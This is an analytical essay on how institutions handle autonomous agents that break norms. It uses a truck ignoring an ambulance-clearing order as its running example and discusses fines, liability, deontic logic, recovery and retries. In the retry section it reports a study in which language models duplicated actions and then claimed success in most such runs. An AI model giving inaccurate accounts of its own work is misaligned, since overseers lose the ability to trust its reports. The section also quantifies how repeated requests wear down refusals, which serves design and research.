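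The ban also covers only the rules that somebody has marked as protecting people. Driving 60 above the limit can kill a pedestrian, yet it counts as an ordinary speeding offence and carries 3 points. Since emergency mode puts time strictly before ordinary penalties, the agent will accept any number of these points to save a single unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan also describe a mode that sets a maximum travel time and minimizes the penalty within it. This seems better suited to most emergencies, because an agent that can arrive in time by driving at 50 has no reason to drive at 85.

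The agent's controller decides whether a situation is an emergency. A delivery company that controlled its own trucks could benefit from calling every late parcel an emergency, so the institution would have to check that claim as it would any other reason for a breach.

The planner also treats every penalty as certain. If an owner multiplied each penalty by the chance of detection, the truck would obey more carefully near cameras. After some improvements, solving took about 3 to 6 seconds per plan in the traffic tests, which used a map with fourteen locations. That would fit within the truck's 30 seconds, but a real junction has more vehicles and changes while the solver is running.

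Tummala's 2023 plan lists as an open issue the possibility of disabling an agent once its penalty points reach a limit. If the points never expired, a truck that had worked at the junction for ten years could be closer to the limit than a reckless one that had just arrived. If waived breaches also counted, a truck might eventually be disabled for protecting cyclists.

### A fine that stops cheats but not honest refusals

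For agents that do weigh fines against safety, the institution needs a fine that is large enough to deter cheats and small enough to leave honest refusals worthwhile. The following model is an illustration with invented figures, and no experiment has tested it. It uses five quantities:

- $G$ is what an agent gains by cheating.
- $d$ is the chance that the institution detects the breach.
- $a$ is the chance that it accepts a false reason.
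- $q$ is the chance that it accepts a true reason.
- $H$ is the harm from complying, as the agent counts it.

A cheat pays the fine $F$ only if the institution detects its breach and then rejects its false reason, which happens with probability $d(1-a)$. Cheating therefore brings no gain if

$$F \ge \frac{G}{d(1-a)}$$

An honest agent announces its refusal, so the institution always knows about it. It pays the fine if the institution rejects its true reason, which happens with probability $1-q$. Refusing costs it less than complying if

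$$F < \frac{H}{1-q}$$

A suitable fine exists only if the first limit is lower than the second. With $G = 9$, $d = 0.5$, $a = 0.1$, $H = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, the fine must be at least 20 to deter cheats but below 15 to leave honest refusals worthwhile, so no fine does both. The table shows what happens when one of these figures changes.

| Change | Fine needed to deter cheats | Fine must stay below | Usable range |
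|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | None |
| $q$ rises to 0.95 | 20 | 30 | From 20 to just below 30 |
| $d$ rises to 0.8 | 12.5 | 15 | From 12.5 to just below 15 |
| $a$ falls to 0 | 18 | 15 | None |
| $H$ rises to 15 | 20 | 150 | From 20 to just below 150 |

Accepting 95% of true reasons instead of 90% halves the number of honest agents that are fined, so it doubles the fine honest agents can tolerate. Rejecting every false reason helps much less, because the institution still misses half of the breaches.

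This affects how strict the check should be. A more lenient check usually accepts more false reasons as well as more true ones. In this example, raising $q$ to 0.95 would still leave a usable range as long as $a$ stayed below 0.4. An institution that tightened its check because it worried about liars might therefore do more harm than it prevented. The earlier figures for undeserved waivers favour a stricter check, but they count errors and leave out how agents respond to the fine.

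An agent's decision depends on the value of $q$ it expects. If owners hear about a truck that was penalized even though there really was a cyclist, they may instruct their own trucks to obey, even though the check is usually accurate. Publishing the results of past cases would help owners estimate $q$ realistically, but it would also help cheats learn which reasons work.

In the model, the institution always notices an agent that announces its refusal, but has only a 50% chance of noticing one that says nothing. If the silent agent can still give its reason after detection, silence halves its expected fine. A single fine therefore also discourages agents from reporting a refusal promptly, and the institution needs prompt reports to check the reason and help the ambulance.

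A lower fine for declared refusals can correct this, even with $q$ at its original value of 0.9. Suppose the institution charges 24 for an undeclared breach and 11 for a declared refusal whose reason it rejects. The expected fines are as follows:

| Agent | Says nothing | Declares a refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheat, who gains 9 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Honest agent, who avoids a harm of 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

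A cheat loses more than it gains in either case, and an honest agent does best by refusing openly. Two fines can therefore work when no single fine would. But if the lower fine fell below 10, a cheat would profit by declaring a false reason.

A fine cannot make a truck move when it is stuck behind a stalled van. If the institution rejects a tenth of true excuses and the fine is 20, the truck's owner pays an average of 2 for each such breach and may decide to avoid the route. A fine for lost messages might encourage owners to maintain their radios, but only if the truck's own equipment caused the loss.

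### Adjusting the fine by observation

An institution rarely knows $G$ or $H$, but it can estimate them, observe the results and change the fine. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) automated this process in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* and evaluated it in a traffic simulator.

One example is a ring road where a city council wants short journeys and few halted cars. The council fines drivers for speeding and for following too closely. Each type of driver has a budget, which is the most it will pay to break a rule. Suppose half of the drivers will pay nothing and the other half will pay up to 1 unit. All of them have a reason to break the rule if the fine is 0, half do if it is 1, and none do if it is 2.

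A fine above every driver's budget would produce full obedience, but Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a norm can be ineffective or even harmful when everyone obeys it. They therefore judge a norm by whether the council's objectives are more likely to be met when drivers obey it than when they break it. They estimate this from observed traffic using a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. The network keeps separate estimates for different conditions, such as heavy traffic with an obstacle on the road.

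When the objectives are met less often than the council requires, the system finds the conditions in which they fail most often and proposes new fines for those conditions. The new fines are meant to reduce violations of a norm if obeying it is associated with meeting the objectives, and to increase them if breaking it is. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that the mechanism quickly identified the best fines in their simulations. The simulations favoured the mechanism by assuming perfect monitoring, accurate estimates of the drivers' preferences, and an unchanging population.

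At the junction, this method could learn that a high fine does harm when cyclists are nearby, and lower the fine at those times. But the network can distinguish only conditions that the institution observes, and the controller does not detect the cyclist hidden behind the truck.

The records would also mislead the institution. Careful trucks obey when the way is clear and refuse when it isn't, so obedience would look very safe in the data. The institution might conclude that more obedience would be safer still and raise the fine. But the additional obedience would come from trucks that had been refusing, including those beside cyclists. To avoid this error, the institution would need to include accurate reasons for past refusals in its data.

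A council should also avoid setting penalties by trial and error when an error could injure people. It can try a higher speeding fine for a week and lower it if queues grow. But too high a fine for staying put could lead trucks to hit cyclists, so the council should use simulations and records of near misses to judge that fine.

### Who pays when the agent owns nothing

The Cournot firms responded to fines because they were prompted to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. A truck's software has no bank account, and if its instructions are to deliver parcels on time and don't mention money, it might ignore a fine of any size. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues more generally that anyone who wants to change an agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

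The penalty therefore has to affect the agent's objectives or a person who can change its behaviour. An institution can try to do this through deposits, reputation, access and liability. The comparison below applies the fine model to each, and it is based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

A deposit ensures there is money to cover at least part of a fine. The owner pays it before the truck enters the junction and gets it back if nothing goes wrong. However, an owner with no other assets cannot lose more than the deposit. If deterring cheats requires a fine of 20 and the deposit is only 12, a cheat in the earlier example expects to lose 5.4 and gain 9. A deposit large enough to cover the fine would solve this but might keep small companies out.

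A bad reputation loses an agent future business, so it can work as a penalty without a payment. This depends on the agent keeping the same identity. If an owner can register the same truck under a new name for 5 units, a bad record never costs the owner more than 5. The institution also has to decide whose record to keep. If a thousand trucks run the same software, a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, which a record for the software version would show more clearly than separate records for each truck. The owner needs a record too, because it may have chosen to put the delivery slot first.

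An institution can easily deny access when it controls the entrance. Unlike a fine, this protects the ambulance route even if the software does not respond to incentives. But the severity of a ban depends on the owner's alternatives. The same ban from one junction can be too weak for an owner who has a good road around it and too harsh for one who doesn't.

Liability puts the cost on the people behind the agent. Gabison and Xian examine how this might work, mainly under US law. The company that supplies an agent may face product liability for a defective design, a manufacturing defect or inadequate warnings. Courts usually apply strict liability to products, so the company can be liable even if it was careful. The person or company that uses the agent, called the principal, may be liable for carelessly selecting or supervising it. A principal can also be vicariously liable, which means being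 responsible for the agent's actions because of the relationship between them.

Which of these rules applies depends partly on whether an AI agent counts as a product or a service, and software has features of both. At the junction, the natural target would be the supplier if its software could not recognise cyclists, or the owner if the owner had ranked punctuality above ambulances or kept using a truck it knew to be faulty.

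Gabison and Xian discuss the argument that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. This argument often favours making the supplier liable, because users may be unable to find or repair a defect. Suppliers object that they can't estimate the risk because they can't foresee every use of their agents. Contracts could divide the risk between the parties, but legislators and courts would first have to clarify who is liable when there is no contract.

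A fine for a breach is different from compensation for the damage, which an institution might require even from an owner whose truck was right to refuse. Liability for injuries also affects the range of fines, because it changes $H$. An owner who must pay if its truck hits a cyclist has a strong reason to make the software count the cyclist's injury. In the example, raising $H$ from 1.5 to 15 turned an empty range into one from 20 to just below 150, a greater improvement than any of the changes to detection or checking.

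This works only if owners remain liable for injuries their trucks cause while following orders. If an owner could escape liability by blaming the controller's order, obeying would be the cheapest choice even with a cyclist next to the truck. $H$ would then be close to zero for an owner that cared only about money, and almost any fine for refusing would be too high.

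## Recovery: serving the purpose of the obligation another way

Fines and liability may change how trucks behave at later junctions, but they don't help the ambulance that is waiting now. At second 30 the truck still hasn't carried out the controller's order, so the controller has to determine whether the order still binds the truck and what else could open a path.

### After the deadline

Once its deadline has passed, an unmet obligation can lapse, persist or be replaced by another. It lapses if late action would be pointless. For example, a vehicle that should have slowed down to reach a traffic light on green has no reason to slow down once the light has changed. Rent persists, because a tenant still owes it after the due date. A caterer who misses a wedding cannot usefully serve the lunch on Monday, but may owe a refund instead.

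If the ambulance is still stuck behind the truck at the junction, moving late helps almost as much as moving promptly, so the order to clear the lane should persist. If the controller has begun to send the ambulance through the right lane, the order must not persist, because the truck would then pull out in front of it. An order that specifies only an action and a deadline doesn't settle whether it still applies after the deadline, so designers should specify this in the order.

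Software that records breaches also has to handle obligations that recur. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) developed a logic for social simulations, in which agents react to their own and one another's breaches. An earlier logic of deadlines could not represent rent, because it allowed no violation once the agent had performed the required action. Under that logic, a tenant who had paid for May could never be in breach for June. Another logic labelled each violation only with the norm that was broken, so it could not distinguish a second missed payment from the first.

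Mellema and Dignum add times to the label:

$$\text{Viol}_{i,a,t_b,t_v}(\varphi)$$

This means that agent $a$ violated norm $i$ at time $t_v$ with respect to the action $\varphi$, under an obligation that began at $t_b$. For an omission, the logic compares the number of deadlines since $t_b$ with the number of times the agent has acted or already incurred a violation. If two rent deadlines have passed and a tenant with no earlier violation has paid only once, one payment is missing and the tenant is in breach. If the tenant had paid twice before the first deadline, there would be no breach.

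A violation stays on the record permanently. Paying late does not erase it but adds an entry showing that the agent repaired it, and a separate entry shows whether the agent has been punished. Because these entries are separate, one norm can refer to another. In one example, a norm forbids littering in a plaza. Each time someone drops a can, a second norm creates a new duty to pick it up before leaving, and only someone who leaves without doing so pays a fine.

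In the logic, a norm can create only one current obligation at a time, so the tenant does not owe June's rent until May's is paid or overdue. This is harmless for rent, but it would be awkward at a junction when two ambulances are approaching and there are two deadlines to meet.

Dropping the fine after a repair works for littering, because picking up the can undoes almost all the harm. At the junction, the same rule would let a truck keep its delivery slot and then help the ambulance find another way round, without being fined for the half-minute the ambulance lost.

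### Chisholm's puzzle

The duty to pick up the can exists only because somebody dropped it. Deontic logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when an agent has breached another obligation. Duties to apologise or pay a late fee are everyday examples. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed with four sentences that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in logic:

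1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

There is nothing contradictory about this story. The trouble starts with standard deontic logic, in which $O\alpha$ means that $\alpha$ is true in every ideal world, a world where everything is as it ought to be. With $g$ for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells them", the obvious translation is

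$$Og, \qquad O(g \to t), \qquad \neg g \to O\neg t, \qquad \neg g$$

Sentences 1 and 2 imply $Ot$, because Jones goes in every ideal world and tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes. Sentences 3 and 4 imply $O\neg t$. The logic has an axiom that an action and its opposite cannot both be obligatory, so the four sentences contradict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* goes through the alternative translations, which avoid the contradiction only by making one sentence follow from another, although none of the four sentences follows from another in ordinary English.

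The truck's situation has the same form. The truck ought to clear the left lane. If it does, it ought not to signal the ambulance to the right lane, because the truck will be there. If it doesn't, it ought to signal the ambulance to the right lane. The truck stays in the left lane. A controller that reasoned in standard deontic logic would conclude both that the truck ought to signal and that it ought not to.

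Dropping the axiom would not solve the controller's problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that without it, in the usual family of deontic logics, a single conflict of this kind makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. One stationary truck would therefore leave the controller with no usable conclusion about any vehicle at the junction.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) traces the fault to a logic that has only two kinds of world, ideal and non-ideal. If Jones stays at home, it is better that he does not tell his neighbours to expect him. But the logic cannot rank that world above the one in which he does tell them, because both are non-ideal. A logic for breaches therefore needs to grade non-ideal worlds. Chisholm's puzzle is still a standard test for new systems. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), for example,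 uses a version in which a manager ought to review a budget, and ought to submit it for approval only if she has reviewed it.

### Reparation chains

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, supply the grades by putting obligations in order. They write

$$A \otimes B \otimes C$$

for "do $A$; failing that, do $B$; failing that, do $C$". Unlike an ordinary "or", the symbol $\otimes$ expresses a preference for whatever comes earlier. Lawmakers don't have to write the chain out themselves, because a rule of inference assembles it from separate norms. In its simplest form, the rule is

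$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Delta, \neg A \vdash B}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash A \otimes B}$$

where $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ are sets of circumstances and $\vdash$ leads from circumstances to what is obligatory in them. If $A$ is obligatory, and $B$ is obligatory when $A$ has not happened, then $B$ is the repair for $A$.

A situation is ideal if the agent does $A$, sub-ideal if it fails to do $A$ but carries out a repair in the chain, and non-ideal if it does neither. Chisholm's sentences 1 and 3 combine into one obligation, that Jones go to his neighbours or, failing that, not tell them he is coming. If he stays at home, the result is sub-ideal if he says nothing and non-ideal if he has told them to expect him. It follows in this logic that he ought not to tell them. This does not contradict his duty to tell them, which applies only if he goes.

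The truck's chain is

$$\text{clear the lane} \;\otimes\; \text{hold still and signal the ambulance to the right lane}$$

(Governatori and Rotolo's language has no "and", so the repair has to count as one action here, or the institution can write two chains that both start with clearing the lane.)

The chain does not depend on why the truck failed to move, so nobody has to investigate before the repair begins. How well it works still varies with the cause:

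| Why the truck stayed | What the chain achieves |
|---|---|
| Lost message | Nothing, because the truck does not know about the order or the ambulance's need |
| Stalled van | The truck can signal, which helps only if the van leaves the right lane passable |
| Cyclist | The truck holds still and signals, and the ambulance can pass if its driver knows where the cyclist is |
| Delivery slot | The truck can signal without losing its slot, so it has little reason not to |

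Strictly, the repair becomes obligatory only at second 30, when the truck has failed to clear the lane. But a truck that detects the cyclist at second 5 can already determine that it won't move in time. The institution should let an announced refusal start the repair immediately, so that the ambulance doesn't wait another 25 seconds unnecessarily.

A chain also ranks the actions, and the ranking can be wrong. The truck's chain puts clearing the lane above holding still, so the outcome with the cyclist counts as sub-ideal even though the truck did the best thing it could. Designers could correct this by requiring the truck to clear the lane only when nobody is in the way. If they leave the chain as it is, they should not use its grades to measure blame.

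Governatori and Rotolo maintain that a breach does not cancel the original obligation. This creates a difficulty called the pragmatic oddity. If someone breaks a promise to a friend and therefore ought to apologise, it follows in many logics that the person ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. At the junction, it would likewise follow that the truck should both move into the right lane and send the ambulance there.

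In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori and Rotolo later proposed combining two obligations into one only if neither depends on violating the other. Signalling is a duty only because the truck did not clear the lane, so the two duties stay separate. This removes the absurd conclusion, but the truck still needs a rule for when the cyclist has passed and it can move. The safest rule is probably that signalling suspends the order to clear the lane until the ambulance is through or the controller renews the order.

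The basic chains also do not specify who must carry out each repair, and it need not be the agent in breach. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives an example from the Act. A "notified body" is an organisation that assesses certain AI systems before they go on the market. If it no longer meets its requirements or fails in its obligations, the authority that supervises it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The truck's chain could likewise end with a duty for the junction's controller. If both earlier duties go unmet, the controller must stop the oncoming traffic and take the ambulance round on that side. This would help in the case of the lost message, where the truck can do nothing.

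### Undoing what was done

Database engineers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all, and one that runs for hours can keep other users waiting for the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$ that makes up for it. The database guarantees one of two sequences:

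$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

The steps for a holiday might be to book a flight, a hotel and a car. If no car is available, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. When a step fails, the database system carries out the compensation, so the method doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever caused the failure.

Compensation can fail in several ways. Other users can see the results of each short transaction as soon as it finishes and may already have acted on them. The airline may charge for the cancellation. Some steps, such as emailing a passport to a stranger, have no compensating transaction.

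Even successful compensation may not serve the purpose of the obligation. Suppose the controller plans to hold back the traffic in the right lane, order the truck to move into that lane, and then send the ambulance down the left. If the truck stays put, compensation would release the right-lane traffic and return the junction to its starting point, but the ambulance now needs the right lane empty. Cancelling the earlier steps is appropriate when a half-finished job is worse than none, as with a hotel booking and no flight. At the junction, the controller should keep holding back the traffic and send the ambulance down the right lane instead.

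In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue that agreements with agents need to prevent breaches because compensation cannot undo every harm. In their design, an agent must prove mathematically that an operation respects the contract before a checking program will run it. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent can commit at most 2,000 euros and can send the passport only to the consulate.

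These limits are prohibitions, so the design can enforce them by preventing violations, but it cannot make the agent finish the job. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the program ends the contract and refunds the family the 300 euros it was holding as the agency's fee. The obligation then lapses, and somebody else has to arrange the holiday if it still matters.

### Giving the task to another agent

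In reassignment, the institution chooses a different agent and asks it to do what the original agent did not. An announced refusal, a missed deadline or a report of a breakdown can trigger reassignment.

To some extent, ordinary obligations already allow their purpose to be served another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who returns your library book, and the natural view is that your obligation is then fulfilled. But under the usual formula, your obligation is to bring about the book's return, so if you did not bring it about, you are in violation even though the book is on the shelf. For an institution, it seems best to record both that the library has its book and that the borrower did not return it. The library can then stop chasing the book without deciding whether the borrower's reason was good.

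Reassignment fails when only the original agent can do the task. No other vehicle can vacate the space that the truck occupies. The controller can still serve the purpose of the obligation by ordering cars in the right lane to pull forward so that the ambulance can use that lane. A substitute may also lack the skill or authority to do the task, or have a good reason to refuse. If a second truck also reports a cyclist, the controller learns about conditions on the road as well as about the trucks.

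Another danger is that both agents do the task. They might pay the same invoice, or the original truck might move just as the cars ahead make room for the ambulance. The institution should withdraw the original order before it issues the new one, and check that the first agent received the withdrawal. If the radio is faulty, the institution may have to choose a substitute task that is safe whatever the first agent does.

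### Planning for exceptions

Designers can also build recovery into the protocol, the agreed pattern of messages between agents. Christie, Chopra and Singh did this in two systems, Bungie (2021) and Mandrake (2022), whose protocols specify what information each agent needs from the others. An agent that doesn't receive the information it expects can act, for example by getting it from a third agent. This requires neither a central coordinator nor a perfectly reliable network. At the junction, an ambulance that had heard nothing from the truck by second 10 could ask the controller for another route.

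This works best when the missing item is a message. If the truck has acknowledged the order and is standing still, agents can use the protocol to learn that the lane is still occupied, but exchanging information will not clear it. A missing message may also just be late, and an agent that acts too soon can cause the duplication described above.

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022) treat exceptions, events that prevent work from continuing normally, as a matter of responsibility between agents. In their approach, the organisation decides in advance which agent must report a given exception and which must deal with it. In the stalled van example, the truck reports that its exit is blocked, and the controller, which can redirect traffic, uses the report to choose another route. The report triggers the recovery, and the agent that deals with the exception can be different from the one that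 failed.

The method therefore depends on the truck's report, but a truck may fail to send one because its radio is dead, and a truck with a delivery slot may send a false one. The agent responsible for handling the exception is also autonomous and may ignore its duty, as the truck did. Designers also cannot assign responsibility for an exception that nobody foresaw. A timer that alerts a human operator when no recovery has started would cover some of these gaps.

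Designers can estimate beforehand whether recovery is likely to be fast enough. In *A normative approach for resilient multiagent systems*, Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues (2023) present ReNo, a framework for systems whose agents may violate norms. It calculates the probability that the system meets a requirement or, after a failure, recovers within a set time. They demonstrate it on a manufacturing scenario with competing public, industrial and environmental requirements. A junction's designers might require the ambulance to be moving again within 20 seconds of a missed deadline in 95% of cases, and compare different recovery plans against that requirement. The accuracy of the results would depend on the probabilities they supplied, including how often trucks refuse and how often a signal reaches the ambulance.

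### Paying for damage without fault

Some recoveries still cause a loss. If the ambulance scrapes a wing while passing through the right lane, someone has to pay for the repair, even if the truck was justified in staying put.

The best-known case on this point is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm hit. No tug would take the ship out, so the crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently and that leaving would have been reckless. It still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense.

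Two years earlier, the Vermont court in *Ploof v. Putnam* had recognised a right to tie up in a storm. *Vincent* adds that a right to use someone else's property in an emergency does not make the use free.

The court also said that the owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had parted without anyone's negligence and the storm had carried the ship into another dock. The owner had to pay because the crew chose to hold the ship against the dock rather than losing control of it. This is close to the difference between a justification and an excuse. By that reasoning, there is a stronger case for making the truck beside the cyclist pay than for making the truck behind the stalled van pay, although neither deserves a fine.

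The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a similar example in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, since the alternative is death, but nearly everyone would agree that the owner should get compensation. One explanation is that the owner still had the right even though the hiker had a good reason to infringe it.

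One objection is that this is a penalty under another name. The truck's owner loses money because the truck did not obey, and software that compares costs has no reason to treat the payment differently because of what the institution calls it. Reparation chains give the objection some support, since Governatori and Rotolo use the same symbol for repairs and sanctions and describe the agent's choice as doing what the norm requires or being sanctioned.

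Compensation and penalties differ in size because compensation equals the loss, while a penalty has to be large enough to deter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the truck would do 3 units of harm to the ambulance service by waiting and 15 to the cyclist by moving and hitting her. If the truck's owner must compensate whoever is harmed, waiting costs the owner 3 and moving costs 15, so the cheaper choice is also the less harmful one. If the owner must also pay a fine of 20 for disobedience, with no waiver, waiting costs 23 and hitting the cyclist becomes the cheaper choice.

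The same figures show why compensation can't replace penalties. A truck that gains 9 by keeping its delivery slot could pay the ambulance service its 3 and still be 6 ahead. And if the ambulance lost no time, the truck would owe no compensation, though it had behaved just as badly. Compensation also should not count towards a suspension or raise the truck's next fine. If it does either, the objection is correct. Mellema and Dignum's separate entries for repair and punishment would let an institution keep the two apart.

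It is less clear that the truck's owner should pay. The shipowner in *Vincent* saved his own ship and the hiker saved his own life, but the truck protected a stranger. Making owners pay every time would still slightly discourage them from buying cautious trucks. Instead, all the junction's users could contribute to a fund that covers losses from justified refusals. The ambulance service would get its repair, and no owner would pay extra just because its truck was the one beside the cyclist.

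## Retry: when to ask the same agent again

Before it reroutes the ambulance, the controller can simply ask the truck again. A retry issues the same obligation to the same agent after a breach. As with recovery, the controller does not have to wait until second 30 if the truck announces a refusal. Asking again does no harm after a radio fault, but if the cyclist is beside the truck, a retry that gets it to move could kill her.

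### What a retry needs

Companies that run large computer networks have long experience of repeating requests. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that many failures are transient, so the same request often succeeds a moment later. Together with the truck's deadline, its advice gives five conditions for a retry:

- The cause can pass. A cyclist rides on, but a truck that is too tall for the next lane stays too tall.
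- Enough time remains. If the truck needs 6 seconds to change lanes, the last useful retry before the deadline is at second 24.
- The action is safe to repeat, in case the truck receives the order twice.
- The number of attempts has a limit.
- The delay between attempts grows.

Growing delays matter because retries can make a fault worse. If too many messages have overloaded the radio channel, immediate repeats add to the load. The usual remedy is capped exponential backoff, in which the sender doubles its wait after each failure until it reaches a maximum. With a first wait of $w$ and a maximum of $m$, the wait after failure number $n$ is

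$$\min(m,\ 2^{n-1}w)$$

If the wait starts at 2 seconds and doubles each time up to a maximum of 8, the first four waits are 2, 4, 8 and 8 seconds. If several trucks missed their orders at once, the controller should also add a small random amount to each wait so that the repeated orders don't collide.

Attempts can multiply when every agent in a chain retries. Amazon Builders' Library describes a request that passes through five layers of software, each of which tries three times, so a failing database at the bottom receives 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. If the ambulance service, the controller and the truck company's dispatcher each tried three times, one request could become 27 orders to the truck. Only one of them should be responsible for retries. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends a maximum number of attempts or a maximum total time, and at the junction the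 deadline can serve as the maximum time.

### Orders that arrive twice

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. "Be out of the left lane" is idempotent, but "move one lane to the right" is not, because a truck that received it twice might change lanes twice. If the controller receives no acknowledgement of its first order, it can't tell whether the order was lost or only the acknowledgement.

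Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine recent language models handle this uncertainty. The models worked with simulated services, such as billing and email, where requests sometimes timed out. When the request had succeeded and only the acknowledgement was missing, frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and retried before the first request arrived.

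Li proves that however carefully an agent checks, if it always retries a lost request in time to finish the task, it must also retry a request that is only late, if it is late enough. Until the late request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on how late a request can be.

The remedy for duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that the receiver uses to recognise repeats. Offering keys on every action reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The models rarely noticed duplicates when they had no keys, and they reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action.

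At the junction, each order could carry a number. If the truck doesn't answer, the controller should resend the order with the same number, so that the truck acts on it only once. After a refusal, the controller needs a new number, or the truck might treat the retry as a late copy and repeat its refusal. The new order should also cancel the old one, or a delayed copy of the old order could get the truck moving after the controller has changed its plan.

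### Matching the retry to the cause

AWS's software retries only errors that are "plausibly transient." AWS's *Retry behavior* adds that the delay should depend on the type of error, with shorter delays for brief network faults. An institution can similarly use the reason for a breach to decide whether and when to ask the agent again.

| Cause | What has to change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | The truck has to receive the order | Resend it unchanged |
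| Cyclist beside the truck | She has to pass | Wait, then ask again |
| Stalled van across the exit | Someone has to move the van | Ask again only once the exit is open |
| Conflict of duties, such as a solid line that the truck may not cross | One duty has to give way | Change the terms, then ask again |
| Standing objection, such as a refusal to write phishing emails | The task itself | Do not retry |
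| Delivery slot | The truck's priorities | Warn the truck once about the penalty, then find another route |

In the solid line case, repeating the order leaves the truck with the same two incompatible duties. A controller with authority over the road markings could also permit the truck to cross the line for the next minute. If it has no such authority, it should not claim to give that permission, and it needs a different order or another route.

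A standing objection is a reason to refuse that waiting alone does not weaken. It resembles a web error caused by the request itself, which the sender should not resend unchanged. Amazon Builders' Library warns that such errors are sometimes temporary, because a request can fail only until new information has spread through the system. The facts behind an objection can also change. An assistant that refuses to send customers' addresses to an outside company might rightly agree once the customers have consented. The institution should therefore ask what would change the agent's answer, and retry only if that happens.

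When the institution doesn't know why the truck hasn't complied, the controller can ask it ("Did you receive order 17, and what is stopping you?") before sending another order. A question is safe to repeat and doesn't press the truck to move.

### The truck's timeline

Suppose the truck beside the cyclist can estimate when she will have passed. The times here are invented:

| Second | Event |
|---:|---|
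| 0 | The controller orders the truck to clear the left lane |
| 2 | The truck refuses, reports a cyclist on its right and expects her to have passed by second 12 |
| 2–14 | The controller turns a camera towards her and prepares another route for the ambulance |
| 14 | The controller asks again, adding that its camera shows the space to be clear |
| 20 | The truck has checked the space itself and left the lane |
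| 30 | The original deadline |

The initial refusal delayed compliance by only a few seconds. The truck still met the original deadline, so there is no breach and the institution has no penalty to waive.

Waiting until second 14 leaves a margin in case the cyclist is slower than expected. Standard backoff would do worse. If the controller started with a delay of 2 seconds after the refusal and doubled it each time, it would retry at seconds 4, 8 and 16. The first two attempts would come while the cyclist was still there, and the third would clear the lane two seconds later than in the table. Backoff is meant for cases when the sender can't estimate when a fault will end, so the controller should use the truck's estimate instead if it is a good one.

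An estimate also makes the truck's reason easier to test. A truck that invented a cyclist to protect its delivery slot has to move at second 14 or invent another excuse. An honest truck might also need more time, perhaps because a second cyclist has arrived. The controller could accept a new estimate up to second 24, after which the truck cannot meet the deadline.

The truck could instead store the order and move at second 12 without another message. That would be faster, but the ambulance may be using the right lane by then. The retry at second 14 confirms that the order still applies.

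### How repeated orders wear down a refusal

Now suppose the controller sends the same order again and again while the cyclist stays beside the truck. If the truck refuses with probability $r$ each time and its answers are independent, the probability that it obeys at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - r^n$$

A truck that refuses 90% of the time looks fairly reliable. The table shows what repetition does to it.

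| Attempts | Chance that the truck obeys at least once |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The truck could refuse an order nine times, then comply on the tenth and hit the cyclist. This could happen if its detector lost sight of her in one reading out of ten and the truck made a new decision each time the order arrived.

The 65% figure assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Suppose instead that 80% of trucks always refuse and the other 20% obey half the time. The average refusal rate is still 90%, but ten attempts get only about 20% of trucks to move. If each truck's chance of refusing stays the same from one attempt to the next, 65% is the highest possible figure for any mixture of trucks with that average.

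Tests on language models suggest that real refusals are mixed in this way. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took non-harmful prompts that a model had refused once and asked each four more times in fresh conversations. The share that drew both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If every prompt had an independent 10% chance of an answer each time, about a third would have drawn both. Most refusals therefore seem more stable than in the simple calculation. But the shares rose to between 22 and 35% under the loosest way of counting, so these figures indicate only an order of magnitude.

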